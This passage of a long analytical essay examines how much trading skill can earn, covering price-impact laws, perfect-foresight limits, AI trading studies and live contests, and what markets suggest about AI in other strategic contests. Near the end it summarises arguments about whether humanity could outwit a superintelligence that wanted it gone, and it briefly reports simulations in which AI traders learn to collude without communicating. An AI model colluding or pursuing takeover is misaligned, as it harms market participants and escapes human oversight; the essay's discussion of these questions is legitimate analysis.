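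The law hardly depends on who is trading or how fast. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, note that a buyer who makes up 0.1% of trading has about the same impact as a faster one who makes up 1%, if both buy the same total. Researchers still disagree about why. One proposal is that other traders adjust their prices as they detect the order. Bouchaud and colleagues doubt this because orders are anonymous, which would make it extremely difficult to work out which ones come from the same buyer. They favour a mechanical cause in the balance of buying and selling. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) also favours a mechanical cause. It finds in Tokyo data that even the small pieces of an order follow a square-root law, and that the effect of each piece then fades.

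If price impact has a mechanical cause, a skilled trader can't avoid it just by hiding the reason for a trade. Skill may still reduce the cost, since Sato and Kanazawa found that *Y* varied between traders even though the square-root relationship did not.

### The best size for a trade

The square-root law determines how much a forecast is worth. Let *e* be the edge, the expected profit on each dollar before price impact. Impact costs *k*√(*Q*/*V*) per dollar, where *k* is a constant for the share, so

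profit = *Q* × (*e* − *k*√(*Q*/*V*)).

A larger trade earns the edge on more dollars but makes every dollar more expensive. The profit is highest where one more dollar adds nothing, which calculus puts at

*e* − (3/2) × *k*√(*Q*/*V*) = 0, or *Q* = (4/9) × (*e*/*k*)² × *V*.

At that size, price impact takes two thirds of the edge. The trader keeps *e*/3 on each dollar, for a total of

profit = (4/27) × (*e*³/*k*²) × *V*.

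The best size therefore grows with the square of the edge, and the profit grows with its cube.

Take a share with $1 billion of trading a day and a daily volatility of 2%. Because the price moves gradually, an average dollar pays two thirds of the order's final impact, once on the way in and again on the way out. With Sato and Kanazawa's average *Y*, that gives *k* = 2 × 2/3 × 0.84 × 2%, or 2.24%. Some of the first impact usually remains when the trader sells and offsets part of the cost, so 2% is a reasonable round figure. The results are:

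| Edge per dollar | Best trade | Share of the day's volume | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.1 million | 0.1% | $370 |
| 0.2% | $4.4 million | 0.4% | $3,000 |
| 0.4% | $18 million | 1.8% | $24,000 |
| 0.8% | $71 million | 7.1% | $190,000 |

Doubling the edge makes the trade eight times as profitable. A firm that earns eight times as much as its rival from the same market may therefore have forecasts that are only twice as good. For the same reason, a modest improvement on today's best forecasts could be worth a lot of money. Trading too much reduces the profit, however, and at two and a quarter times the most profitable size, price impact cancels it entirely.

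The same trade-off determines a strategy's capacity. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025), a study of gold futures, uses a similar curve, in which gains grow in proportion to the money invested but impact costs grow with the 3/2 power of that amount. The paper suggests that the strategy could handle hundreds of millions of dollars.

Capacity also depends on how long the trader holds each position. Prices typically move about five times as far over 25 days as over one day. A 25-day forecast that is equally accurate relative to that movement has five times the edge, so the most profitable trade is 25 times as large and earns 125 times as much. The trader can make only a twenty-fifth as many such trades, so yearly profit is five times as large. This is one reason slow funds can manage more money than Medallion, though by Grinold's law the information ratio falls to a fifth.

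### Where the square-root law fails

The law has been reliable only for orders of moderate size. *Co-impact* (2018) finds that it works fairly well when an order makes up between 0.1% and 10% of trading. According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the law also requires that traders fill the order neither very quickly nor very slowly.

For smaller orders, impact is closer to linear in order size, as *Crossover from linear to square-Root market impact* (2018) found in about 8 million orders. In that range, doubling the edge multiplies the profit by four instead of eight. The survey *Order flow and price formation* (2021) reports that a logarithmic curve fits the whole range better than a square root.

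Crowding partly explains why the square-root rule fails for small orders. Investors often buy the same share at the same time, so someone with a tiny order also pays for the price rise that the others cause. *Co-impact* finds that the rule fits better when these simultaneous orders are treated as one large order. Firms with the same forecast therefore have to share its capacity.

The impact of orders above 10% of trading volume is hard to study because traders choose when to place them. If a fund buys more whenever the price dips, its large orders will seem to have less impact than they do. This makes it harder to estimate what a far better forecaster could earn, since that trader would want to place orders this large. In the example above, the best trade with an edge of 1.6% would be 28% of the day's volume, a size whose impact nobody knows reliably.

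### Perfect foresight for ten seconds

The most a forecaster could earn is the profit of someone who knows the future. Kearns, Kulesza and Nevmyvaka (2010), in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability*, calculated this profit for very short trades. Their imaginary trader knows every future price, buys or sells at prices others have posted, and reverses the trade after a fixed time. The trader also knows how many shares to trade and skips any trade that would lose money.

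Kearns and colleagues used complete order records for 19 heavily traded Nasdaq shares in 2008, then extended the results to 6,279 American shares. When the trader held each position for 10 seconds, it made $3.4 billion from the 19 shares and an estimated $21 billion from the whole market. When it held each position for 10 milliseconds, the whole-market estimate fell to $21 million. Prices rarely move far enough in 10 milliseconds to cover the spread, the gap between the posted buying and selling prices.

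Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the trader pays no fees and that the trader's orders have no lasting effect on prices. The second assumption allows the same opportunity to be counted up to 100 times a second. At an ordinary institutional rate of 0.6 cents a share for each purchase or sale, fees on the 19 stocks would have come to $2.3 billion, or two thirds of the profit, though a trader who knew the future would save some of that by skipping the least profitable trades.

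The $21 million limit is based on how long a trader holds a position, not on how fast the trader reacts. A firm that wins a race by microseconds can keep the shares for much longer, so its profits may be far higher. The calculation also leaves out market makers, who earn the spread instead of paying it.

Trading with perfect foresight over 10 seconds would involve almost no risk. Kearns and colleagues cite a simulation of currency trading in which an all-knowing trader's Sharpe ratio rose above 5,000. But the trader's profit in dollars would be limited by how much other people were willing to trade at each moment.

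### Perfect foresight for five years

Over longer periods, perfect foresight earns much more but no longer removes the risk. Gray (2016), in *Even God Would Get Fired as an Active Investor*, imagined an investor who knew which of the 500 largest American companies would do best over the next five years. The investor bought the top tenth, held them for five years, then repeated the process. From 1927 to 2016, this portfolio returned about 29% a year, compared with about 10% for the market.

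Yet the portfolio chosen with perfect foresight lost about 76% of its value between 1929 and 1932, because even the companies with the best five-year returns fell sharply along the way. Also shorting the companies with the worst returns raised the portfolio's returns, but it still lost more than 40% at one point. Clients who did not know that the manager could see the future would probably have withdrawn their money, as clients do in Shleifer and Vishny's account of arbitrage.

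### Room for skill at different speeds

A rough estimate for one-day trades can fill the gap between these two calculations. Suppose a trader knows every American share's price movement a day ahead and trades 10% of the volume, the highest fraction for which the square-root law is well supported. With a daily volatility of 2%, the average movement is about 1.6%. Price impact reduces this by about 0.6 percentage points, to about 1%. Kearns and colleagues put American share trading at $52 trillion in 2008, so the trader would make about 1% of $5.2 trillion, or $50 billion. The true maximum could be several times higher, since the trader could concentrate on the largest movements and exceed 10% of the volume.

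Real traders' profits are lower than these limits by very different amounts:

| Holding time | With perfect foresight | Real results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, American shares, 2008 | At most $21 billion | $1.5–3 billion |
| 1 day, American shares, 2008 volume | Roughly $50 billion | $7 billion for Medallion in 2007, in all its markets |
| 5 years, large American companies | 29% a year | About 10% for the market |

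The real figure for 10 seconds is Arnuk and Saluzzi's estimate, which Kearns and colleagues cite, for high-speed firms that trade at posted prices. Other estimates reached $25 billion, but they included market making. If Arnuk and Saluzzi were right, these firms already earned 7% to 14% of what an all-knowing trader could have made, and a higher share after adjusting for fees and double counting. Kearns and colleagues thought that catching even 10% of the opportunities would be a phenomenal achievement. A much better forecaster could perhaps have earned a few times as much as the existing firms this way, but not a hundred times as much.

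Room for profit also seems limited when shares are held for about one day. Medallion alone made about a seventh of the rough maximum for American shares, though some of its profit came from futures and foreign markets. Other firms with similar holding times made additional profit. Markets have grown since 2008, which raises both the limit and the firms' profits.

Over five years, the perfect portfolio beat the market by about 19 percentage points a year. Fama and French estimate that only about one mutual fund manager in forty has a true gross alpha above 2.5% a year, about an eighth of that gap. Buffett beat the S&P 500 by about 7 points a year from 1984 to 2016, but he used borrowed money. The sums involved are also much larger than in fast trading, because an investor can take months to build a position. Beating the market by 19 points on $1 trillion would earn an extra $190 billion a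 year, although orders that large would move prices by an unknown amount.

Nobody knows how much of that gap skill could close, because five-year returns depend partly on inventions, wars and other events that may be impossible to foresee. Slow investors, such as those who forecast five years ahead, also get very few chances to learn from mistakes and have too little data to know which forecasts to trust. But they could invest far more money than fast traders, who have plenty of data but soon run out of shares to buy at a good price. A more capable trader would therefore have the most to gain over months or years, if it could learn from something other than past returns.

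## How well AI systems trade

Mutual fund managers barely beat their benchmarks, either because there is little more profit to be made from public information or because managers use it poorly. Ed deHaan, Suzie Noh and two colleagues tried to find out which in a 2025 working paper, *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*. They built an "AI analyst" and calculated how much following its advice would have added to the earnings of about 3,300 American stock funds between 1990 and 2020.

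### The AI analyst

The analyst is a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts shares by a series of questions about the data. According to CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025), the researchers retrained it every year on an expanding set of data that began in 1980. It used 170 variables, including company accounts, analysts' forecasts and interest rates, all of them public. Walsh (2025), in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, describes the procedure for each quarter:

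1. The analyst sorted shares into ten groups by predicted performance.
2. Where possible, it swapped a fund's weaker holdings for similar shares with better predictions, keeping the fund's risk and number of holdings about the same.
3. It sold the very worst holdings and put the money into an index fund.
4. At the end of the quarter, the researchers compared the two portfolios and reset the fund to its real holdings.

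The average fund earned $2.8 million of alpha a quarter. The analyst's changes added another $17.1 million a quarter, and the analyst beat 93% of managers over the lifetimes of their funds. An extra $68 million or so a year would have taken an average fund most of the way to the top 1% in Berk and van Binsbergen's study, though they used a different benchmark.

The AI analyst relied mostly on simple variables, such as a company's size and how much its shares traded, but its advantage came from combining them in complicated ways. It also took less risk. McKenna (2025), in *This Stanford professor built a 'Terminator' AI fund manager that crushed 93%*, reports that when the researchers let the analyst build whole portfolios, it put an average of 42% of the money into index funds and did just as well. Many managers would apparently have gained by dropping their weakest ideas, which takes less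 foresight than finding winners.

DeHaan and his co-authors interpret the $17.1 million as a cost. If managers could have earned that much more by hiring analysts and buying computers, and chose not to, the extra research must have cost at least that much. But the average fund charged only $3.6 million a quarter in fees, so a manager who found a cheaper way to do this research could have become very rich. Some managers probably didn't know how. Random forests in their modern form date from 2001, so no manager could have used this AI analyst in 1990.

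On either explanation, typical professionals fell well short of the best possible use of public information. That counts against the shallow reading for those decades, but it is weaker evidence about today because the analyst had no rivals with the same tool. Noh told Walsh that if every investor used it, "much of the advantage would go away". Chen and Welch found that published patterns have earned almost nothing among larger companies since 2006, which suggests that some of the advantage has already gone.

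Real funds also face obstacles that a simulation can understate. *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (Hu, Rohrer and Zhang, 2026) measures how closely American funds' trades follow the signals of a neural network that uses public data. Such signals are hard to turn into profit because they are short-lived, trading on them is expensive, and they often concern shares that are difficult to arbitrage.

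### Models that already know the outcome

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text that describes most of financial history. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on accounts of that month's crash and the recovery. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, and telling the model to ignore what happened does not reliably remove it. A random forest trained only on data up to 1990 can be tested on 1991 without this bias because it contains no information about that year.

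Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes a paper, *Profit Mirage*, that compared the performance of AI trading agents before and after their training data ended. Some agents earned thousands of percent in the earlier period. In the later period, the best agents' performance fell by at least half, and the returns of many agents were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Another remedy is to hide which companies the model is trading. Klement (2026) reports in *AI cannot pick stocks* that researchers at Tsinghua University did this for Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, but a version of Kimi, another Chinese model, lost 24.2%. Klement was unimpressed. A record of just over two years is short, especially for one model picked out of several.

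The choice of shares can also make a model look better than it is. Most published tests of trading agents cover a handful of famous companies for a year or less. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing system called FINSABER, built to examine two such agents, FinMem and FinAgent. FinMem's developers had reported that it gained 62% on Tesla shares over six months when the shares fell 20%. When Li, Kim and colleagues repeated the test, FinMem gained 5% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 20% with a smaller version of the same model.

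They then ran both agents on American shares from 2004 to 2024. They drew the shares from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock market. The agents decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold each share, and could not sell short. The table compares them with simply holding the same shares:

| Strategy | Random shares: yearly return | Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
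|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

FinAgent returned 14%, but its alpha was not statistically significant. An agent with no skill would show an alpha that large about a third of the time. Both FinAgent and FinMem took too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell. FinMem also traded so often that its commissions were five to nine times FinAgent's.

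Li and colleagues corrected for the choice of shares but not for look-ahead bias. The underlying models had probably been trained on text about much of the period, which should have helped the two agents, but the agents still did worse than buying and holding. This counts against them but is only weak evidence about newer agents, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and both agents considered each share separately instead of managing a portfolio.

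### Live contests

Live trading avoids look-ahead bias completely, because a model can't have seen future prices. The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, run by the American startup Nof1. Each model receives real money and trades without human intervention, and its gains and losses are public (Sina, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？*, 2026).

In the first season, which ended in November 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies for just over a fortnight with $10,000 each. Only two made a profit, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

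| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Nof1 then gave eight models $10,000 each for four two-week contests in American technology shares. The task varied between contests. One used high leverage, for example, and in another Nof1 told the models how their rivals were doing. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

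In April 2026 the University of Hong Kong began a longer contest in which ten models started with $100,000 each and traded mainly currencies at live prices. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports that results after six weeks ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, with GPT-5.4 close to break-even, though one passage lists Kimi, not Qwen, as having the best return. Models' results on reasoning and coding tests poorly predicted how well they traded.

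These rankings are mostly noise. Suppose one of six models had an information ratio of 2, close to Medallion's before fees, and the other five had no skill. If luck affected all six equally, the skilled model would come first in a two-week contest only about 26% of the time, compared with 17% if it had no skill either. Qwen won both the cryptocurrency and the currency contests, but the winner of the first had a one-in-ten chance of winning the second by luck, and the contests used different versions of Qwen. DeepSeek fell from second place in the cryptocurrency contest to last in the currency contest.

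Luck is a less convincing explanation for how many models lost money. Only six of the 32 share-trading results were profitable. If each had an even chance of making a profit, the probability of six or fewer doing so would be about 1 in 3,700. The real odds are less extreme because the models traded similar shares over the same two weeks. Excessive trading probably contributed to the losses. In one contest, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. If each of Qwen's trades was worth $10,000 and cost 0.02%, costs alone would have used up 28% of its starting money. In Hong Kong, DeepSeek and Claude both made more than 1,000 trades and were among the biggest losers.

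Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, says that language models are good at research but misjudge how much each piece of information should matter. He says they also trade at the wrong times and in the wrong sizes.

Other contests had similar results. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, followed 11 of them. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Making a profit is a low standard for trading shares, because an index fund might have made more over the same period.

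Public contests probably understate what current AI systems can do. Moran points out that the models lack the private research and cheap execution available inside a good hedge fund. People with a profitable system also have little reason to enter. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, had not yet seen an AI trading bot with a lasting advantage, but argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that anyone who builds one will keep it quiet. Newer models have also replaced all those in these contests. Doug Clinton, whose firm runs a fund based on language models, says language models tend to get better at predicting company earnings with each release. As of May 2026, his firm's best result was predicting the direction of earnings estimates correctly 68% of the time, though share prices may already reflect much of the information in such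 predictions.

### Tools for people and systems that decide

Most investment firms use language models to summarise news, draft memos and speed up research, while people remain responsible for trades. *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* describes a 2026 paper, *The Alpha Illusion*, that recommends a similar division of work among machines. A language model would extract facts from news and company filings, a separate statistical model would make the forecast, and other programs would decide the size of the trade and carry it out. This arrangement would avoid some of the mistakes Azhang describes.

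AI may also be able to take over much of the human part. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) predicted the direction of 71% of mutual fund managers' trades from their past behaviour. But imitating an average manager would only reproduce an average manager's returns, so this is better evidence of which jobs are routine than of how to beat the market.

Some funds already let machine learning make most of the decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (NBER, 2026), Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu studied these funds using regulatory filings, job advertisements and the strategy descriptions of 7,896 American hedge funds. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if it described using AI to predict prices and generate trading signals. They found that such funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017, but that the difference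 has been indistinguishable from zero since then.

AI-driven funds also beat other funds run by the same firm, by about 0.35 percentage points a month, so better firms probably don't fully explain the early advantage. But biases in hedge fund databases may exaggerate the early results, which were good only compared with other hedge funds. An index of AI hedge funds gained 115% from January 2011 to January 2020, while the S&P 500 gained 210%, according to Alpha Architect (2024). Much of that gap may reflect lower exposure to a rising market rather than poor forecasting.

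AI-driven funds may have lost their advantage by all making the same trades. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) offers a theory of this kind. In its model, a trading signal now loses half its value in 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI, so only about a tenth of the profit would remain after five years instead of more than half. These figures come from assumptions about how widely traders use AI and how similar their systems are, not from measured profits.

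The hedge fund data fit that theory poorly. The average correlation between the returns of pairs of AI-driven funds was only 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds with the same type of strategy, so the AI-driven funds were making quite different trades. Competition may still have reduced their profits, since many firms that don't describe themselves as AI-driven use similar methods, and each fund could have lost opportunities to a different set of rivals.

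Bridgewater, an American hedge fund firm, runs one of the larger funds that rely mainly on machine learning. The fund, AIA Labs, has raised more than $5 billion. It gained 11% in 2025, according to *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025* (Kumar, 2026). Bridgewater's flagship fund, Pure Alpha II, gained 34% that year, but it had averaged less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024, so a single year is a poor basis for comparing the two. The AI fund's 11% could even be the better result if it took much less risk, but its volatility is not public.

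Funds run by High-Flyer, a Chinese firm that trades with machine learning, returned an average of about 57% in 2025, according to press reports, in a strong year for Chinese shares. High-Flyer's founder also started DeepSeek, whose general-purpose model came last in the Hong Kong contest. High-Flyer's better results suggest that specialised trading systems shouldn't be judged by how well chatbots trade.

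### A model in which AI learns only from prices

In *The Limits of AI Trading*, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) use a theoretical model to study when AI traders should beat humans. In the model, humans and AIs repeatedly trade an asset whose true value *v* changes each time. Each human trader gets a private, noisy estimate of *v*, while the AI traders see only the price *p*. Other people buy and sell at random, which makes the price a less precise indicator of *v*, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

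A trader who buys *x* units earns

(*v* − *p*)*x* − (γ/2)*x*²,

where the last term is a trading cost that rises steeply with the size of the order. The AI traders learn by reinforcement learning, which means trying different rules and gradually favouring the ones that earn more. Dou and colleagues prove that under certain conditions they all end up with the same rule:

*x* = (E[*v* | *p*] − *p*) / γ.

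E[*v* | *p*] is the average true value of the asset when its price is *p*. If assets priced at $110 are worth $112 on average, the AI traders buy at $110. This is the best rule for someone who knows only the price, so their reasoning has no weakness.

Under this rule, each AI trader's expected profit is the square of the gap between E[*v* | *p*] and *p*, divided by 2γ. The gap shrinks as more AI traders buy underpriced assets and sell overpriced ones. Halving the gap cuts each trader's profit by three quarters, and that profit approaches zero as the number of AI traders grows without limit.

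The model has two types of human trader. Naive traders use their own signals correctly but ignore what they could infer from the price about other traders' signals. Sophisticated traders use both sources of information, and at the highest level of sophistication they always earn more than the AI traders.

Even the naive humans beat the AI traders if there is enough random trading, because the price then contains little information. With less random trading, the AI traders can win, but only when the humans' signals are moderately accurate. The naive humans do well by relying on their signals when these are very accurate, and when the signals are very poor, human trading puts too little information into the price for the AI traders to learn from. In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, 30% of traders are naive humans, 30% are sophisticated humans and 40% are AI. The naive humans are certain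 to win if the volatility of random trading is above 0.3 on the model's scale, and the AI traders have a chance when it is below 0.15.

### What changes if the AI has its own information

Most of these conclusions follow from the assumption that AI traders have no private information. A fully sophisticated human sees the same price as the AI and also has a private signal. That person could copy the AI's rule and improve on it whenever the signal helped, so the AI could never outperform them. The same assumption explains why naive humans can win and why the AI can learn only what human trading has already put into prices. Dou and colleagues made this assumption to separate the effects of learning from those of better information.

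In this model, a private signal is any estimate of value that other traders lack, even one based on careful reading of public documents. DeHaan's AI analyst used 170 public variables and beat most managers, so a trader who sees only prices can't represent it. An AI system that read company filings better than anyone else would have the strongest signal in the market, and the argument that the best humans must win would then favour the AI.

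The finding that profits fall depends less on this assumption. Traders with the same information and the same rule compete away one another's profit whether they are people or machines, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. But the finding requires them to use the same rule. AI systems with different data or ideas would not reduce each other's profits as quickly, and the low correlation between real AI-driven funds suggests that they do differ in this way.

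AI traders with private signals might earn more than they would in a competitive market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found in simulations that informed AI traders could learn to hold back from competing with one another without any agreement or communication. The extra profits would come from collusion, so they would not measure forecasting skill.

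An AI system's access to the best information probably depends on who owns the system. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, argues that language models make public documents cheaper to analyse but cannot reach confidential data, personal contacts or judgement that investors have never written down. But wealthy firms can train models on data that nobody else has, which could widen their lead over everyone who uses ordinary chatbots.

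### Trading firms as AI laboratories

Jane Street is spending heavily on this approach. It has agreed to buy $6 billion of computing power from the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*, and also trains models in its own data centre. Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center* describes a Texas site with 4,032 specialised AI chips. Hudson River Trading, a rival, trains its models inside a Norwegian mountain. Blockworks reports that general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic are not good enough at turning years of market data into short-term price predictions.

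Jane Street took in $16.1 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, about two fifths of its total for 2025. Nobody outside the firm can tell how much of this came from AI. But the firm can afford to test whether better models make better forecasts, and it has chosen to buy much more computing power.

Ron Minsky, who helps lead Jane Street's technology group, thinks trading may ultimately require general intelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trading is "AGI complete", meaning that every unsolved problem on the way to artificial general intelligence could matter to it. A trader has to work out what things are worth, and almost anything in the world can affect that. For example, a better understanding of chemistry might help a trader value a drug company, and knowing more about politics might help with a government's bonds.

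If Minsky is right, there is a lot of room for superior skill, because no trader has come close to using all the knowledge that could improve a forecast. Minsky's employer wants to hire AI researchers, so it has an interest in making trading sound fascinating to them. The argument is still plausible, and it fits Da and colleagues' finding that traders can learn very little about a share's true alpha from past returns alone. But it is about how hard it is to make the best possible forecast, and that forecast might earn little if rivals with similar models had already moved the price.

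Speed also limits how much intelligence a trading firm can use. For some of Jane Street's strategies, Minsky says, a computer must respond within 100 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel the length of a basketball court. A large language model might be a million times slower. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading says such models are good at predicting prices a minute ahead but take too long to produce the prediction. His work is largely a search for the best balance between speed and accuracy, since making a model more accurate usually makes it slower. Larger models should therefore be most useful for trades that last minutes or longer, in which firms can also invest more money.

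## What markets can show about other strategic contests

An AI system that could out-trade Jane Street would make its owners rich, but people who argue about the dangers of AI mostly have other contests in mind, such as building companies, winning elections and fighting wars. Both sides of that argument can use the same market results as evidence about these contests. The results are appealing evidence because they are measured in money, every day, for thousands of participants.

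### The argument that more skill would not help

The shallow reading of markets, extended to other contests, goes like this:

1. Professional investors are able, well paid and well equipped, yet hardly any of them beat the market for long.
2. They fail because nobody could do much better. Most of the error left in their forecasts comes from chance.
3. Business, politics and war are at least as hard to predict as share prices.
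4. Therefore a much more capable AI would do little better in those contests than able people do.

The mutual fund records support the claim that few professionals win for long. The claim about chance is much less secure. Narayanan and Kapoor make a general version of it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think machines will far outperform people at only a few real-world tasks, as they do at chess. In many other areas, they expect a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can remove, and they think trained people are already close to that limit.

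François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, gives a reason to think so in a series of March 2026 posts quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, in effect how much a mind can make of the information it has, and says there is a best possible ratio. He therefore compares getting smarter to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a tower higher. He accepts that clever people fall short of the best possible ratio and that machines have more speed and memory, but says people can get much of that speed and memory from tools.

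Da, Nagel and Xiu found a limit on what traders can learn from past returns, which is the best support for Chollet in finance. But a limit on what a mind can do with its information doesn't restrict how much information it can gather. Most fund managers also seem to have been well below the limit, since deHaan's AI analyst beat 93% of them using public data.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that unpredictability limits the value of strategic skill, and they do so without relying on markets. Forecasting errors grow the further ahead one looks, they argue, until the best method does no better than a rule of thumb. Elaborate weather models, for example, do better for days or weeks and then lose their advantage. Companies and countries contain many people who are hard to predict, so a plan that spans years soon extends beyond the period in which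 better forecasting helps. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to make a much better engineer than chief executive. They also think an AI with long-term goals should be matched against a group of people who have AI tools for short tasks, rather than people without AI.

Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores from the Swedish army. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the average man and economists 1.0, but members of parliament scored only 0.7 and the chief executives of large companies 0.85. They argue that leaders would come from the top 0.1% if processing information were the key to leadership.

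I think this is weaker than it looks.

The same scores rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 for chief executives with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for those with 250 or more. A job that calls for several talents will also rarely go to the person with the most of one of them, so the scores are little guide to how someone would perform who had far more intelligence and everything else a leader needs. Barak and Edelman reply that companies would already hire cleverer executives if doing so were profitable. That assumes the market for executives is efficient, which is harder to believe than that the market for shares is.

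Barak and Edelman's account of time horizons fits Renaissance's record, which is much better over days than over months. But a strategist who revises the plan every week needs only short forecasts, and being slightly better at each revision adds up. A commenter on their essay also pointed out that an AI needs only one long plan that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists.

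### The argument that the market is a strong opponent

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, draw the opposite lesson from the difficulty of beating the market. They argue that humanity could not win against a superintelligence that wanted it gone. Their reasoning, set out as steps, is roughly this:

1. A market price pools the knowledge of many people, because anyone who trades on a fact moves the price towards what the fact implies.
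2. The price therefore forecasts better than almost any of those people could alone.
3. So investors who fail to beat it have lost to a very strong opponent. They have not shown that skill is useless.
4. A superintelligence would be at least as strong an opponent, and in every kind of contest.
5. Therefore people should not expect to outwit it.

In their example, an uncle buys Nintendo shares because he loves Super Mario. The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too.

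Yudkowsky and Soares call the general idea relative efficiency. Alice is "epistemically efficient" relative to Bob, within some subject, if Bob can't predict any of the ways in which she is mistaken. For a numerical forecast, this implies

E(outcome − Alice's forecast | what Bob knows) = 0.

This is Fama's fair game with Bob's knowledge in place of public information. Alice may be badly wrong, but Bob can't tell in which direction. If very advanced aliens estimated the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, they would miss the exact number, but nobody on Earth could say whether their estimate was too high or too low.

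Alice is "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob if he can't predict how her choices will fall short of her goals. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen is efficient relative to most players, but not relative to the chess program Stockfish. The gap in skill has to be large, because an amateur can still spot real blunders by a slightly better player. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, the amateur should doubt their own analysis.

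The account of prices is sound, and it removes the main support for the shallow argument, since losing to a strong opponent doesn't show that a stronger one can't exist. But the account doesn't show that there is much room to outperform the market either. Funds would have the same records if prices were nearly perfect, so evidence of room has to come from winners such as Medallion.

The inference from markets to a superintelligence also needs more support. Prices are accurate because thousands of people with different knowledge stake money on them, and a single AI system doesn't get that variety just by being intelligent. Even a large group with varied knowledge can miss something. Yudkowsky and Soares mention friends who made money in 2020 by foreseeing how lockdowns would affect share prices.

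A lack of skill also does unusually little harm in a market. An investor who can't predict any errors in prices can still get the average return by buying an index fund, and there is no equivalent option in chess or war.

### Why equals get even results

Investors sometimes call the underlying problem the paradox of skill: as players become more evenly matched, luck decides more of the results, however good the players are. The Elo system makes this easy to calculate. If one chess player's rating is *d* points above another's, the better player's expected score per game is

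1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Ignoring draws, the number of games it takes for the expected lead to reach twice the typical effect of luck is as follows:

| Rating lead | Expected score | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | No number is enough |
| 20 | 52.9% | About 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | About 190 |
| 200 | 76.0% | About 11 |

The formula uses only the difference between players' ratings. A club whose members are all rated 1,200 has the same even results as a club whose members are all rated 2,800, although anyone in the second club would easily beat anyone in the first. A visitor rated 200 points above the members would score 76% at either club.

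We can't infer the average level of skill from the average result, as Sharpe's arithmetic showed, or from the spread of results, as the Elo formula shows. If fund managers are about equally skilled, the differences in their results will look like luck whether they are close to perfect play or far below it. In tic-tac-toe, even results do accompany perfect play, but we know that from studying the game, not from the scores.

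The rating formula can't be used to determine whether a chess player rated 3,000 is possible. Computers settled that question by winning games at that level. Medallion's trading record is similar evidence that superior skill is possible in short-term trading.

### A larger share of the same prize

In a zero-sum contest, winning more often doesn't make the prize bigger, and if both sides get better, the results return to where they were. Grace imagines superb virtual prosecutors facing superb virtual defence lawyers, with trials coming out much as they do now.

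If only one side improves, it takes more of a fixed prize, but the gains from further improvement soon shrink. Suppose two players split $100 in proportion to their expected scores. Equally skilled players get $50 each. A player with a lead of 200 Elo points gets $76, and one with a lead of 400 gets $91. The first 400 points therefore add $41, about four fifths of the $50 that even an unlimited lead could add. So a contest can have many levels of skill and still offer little extra reward for reaching the highest ones.

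A fixed prize limits how much wealth an AI could create by trading, which is reassuring, but people could still lose most of what they have to a better player.

### How markets differ from business, politics and war

An inference from markets to other contests depends on how alike they are. Roughly, they compare as follows:

| | Markets | Business | Politics | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices that pool information | For every listed share | For listed companies, but not for each decision | Betting on some elections | Almost none |
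| Copying a rival's method | Often easy once it is public | Easy for many products, hard for know-how | Fairly easy | Easy for tactics, slow for industry |
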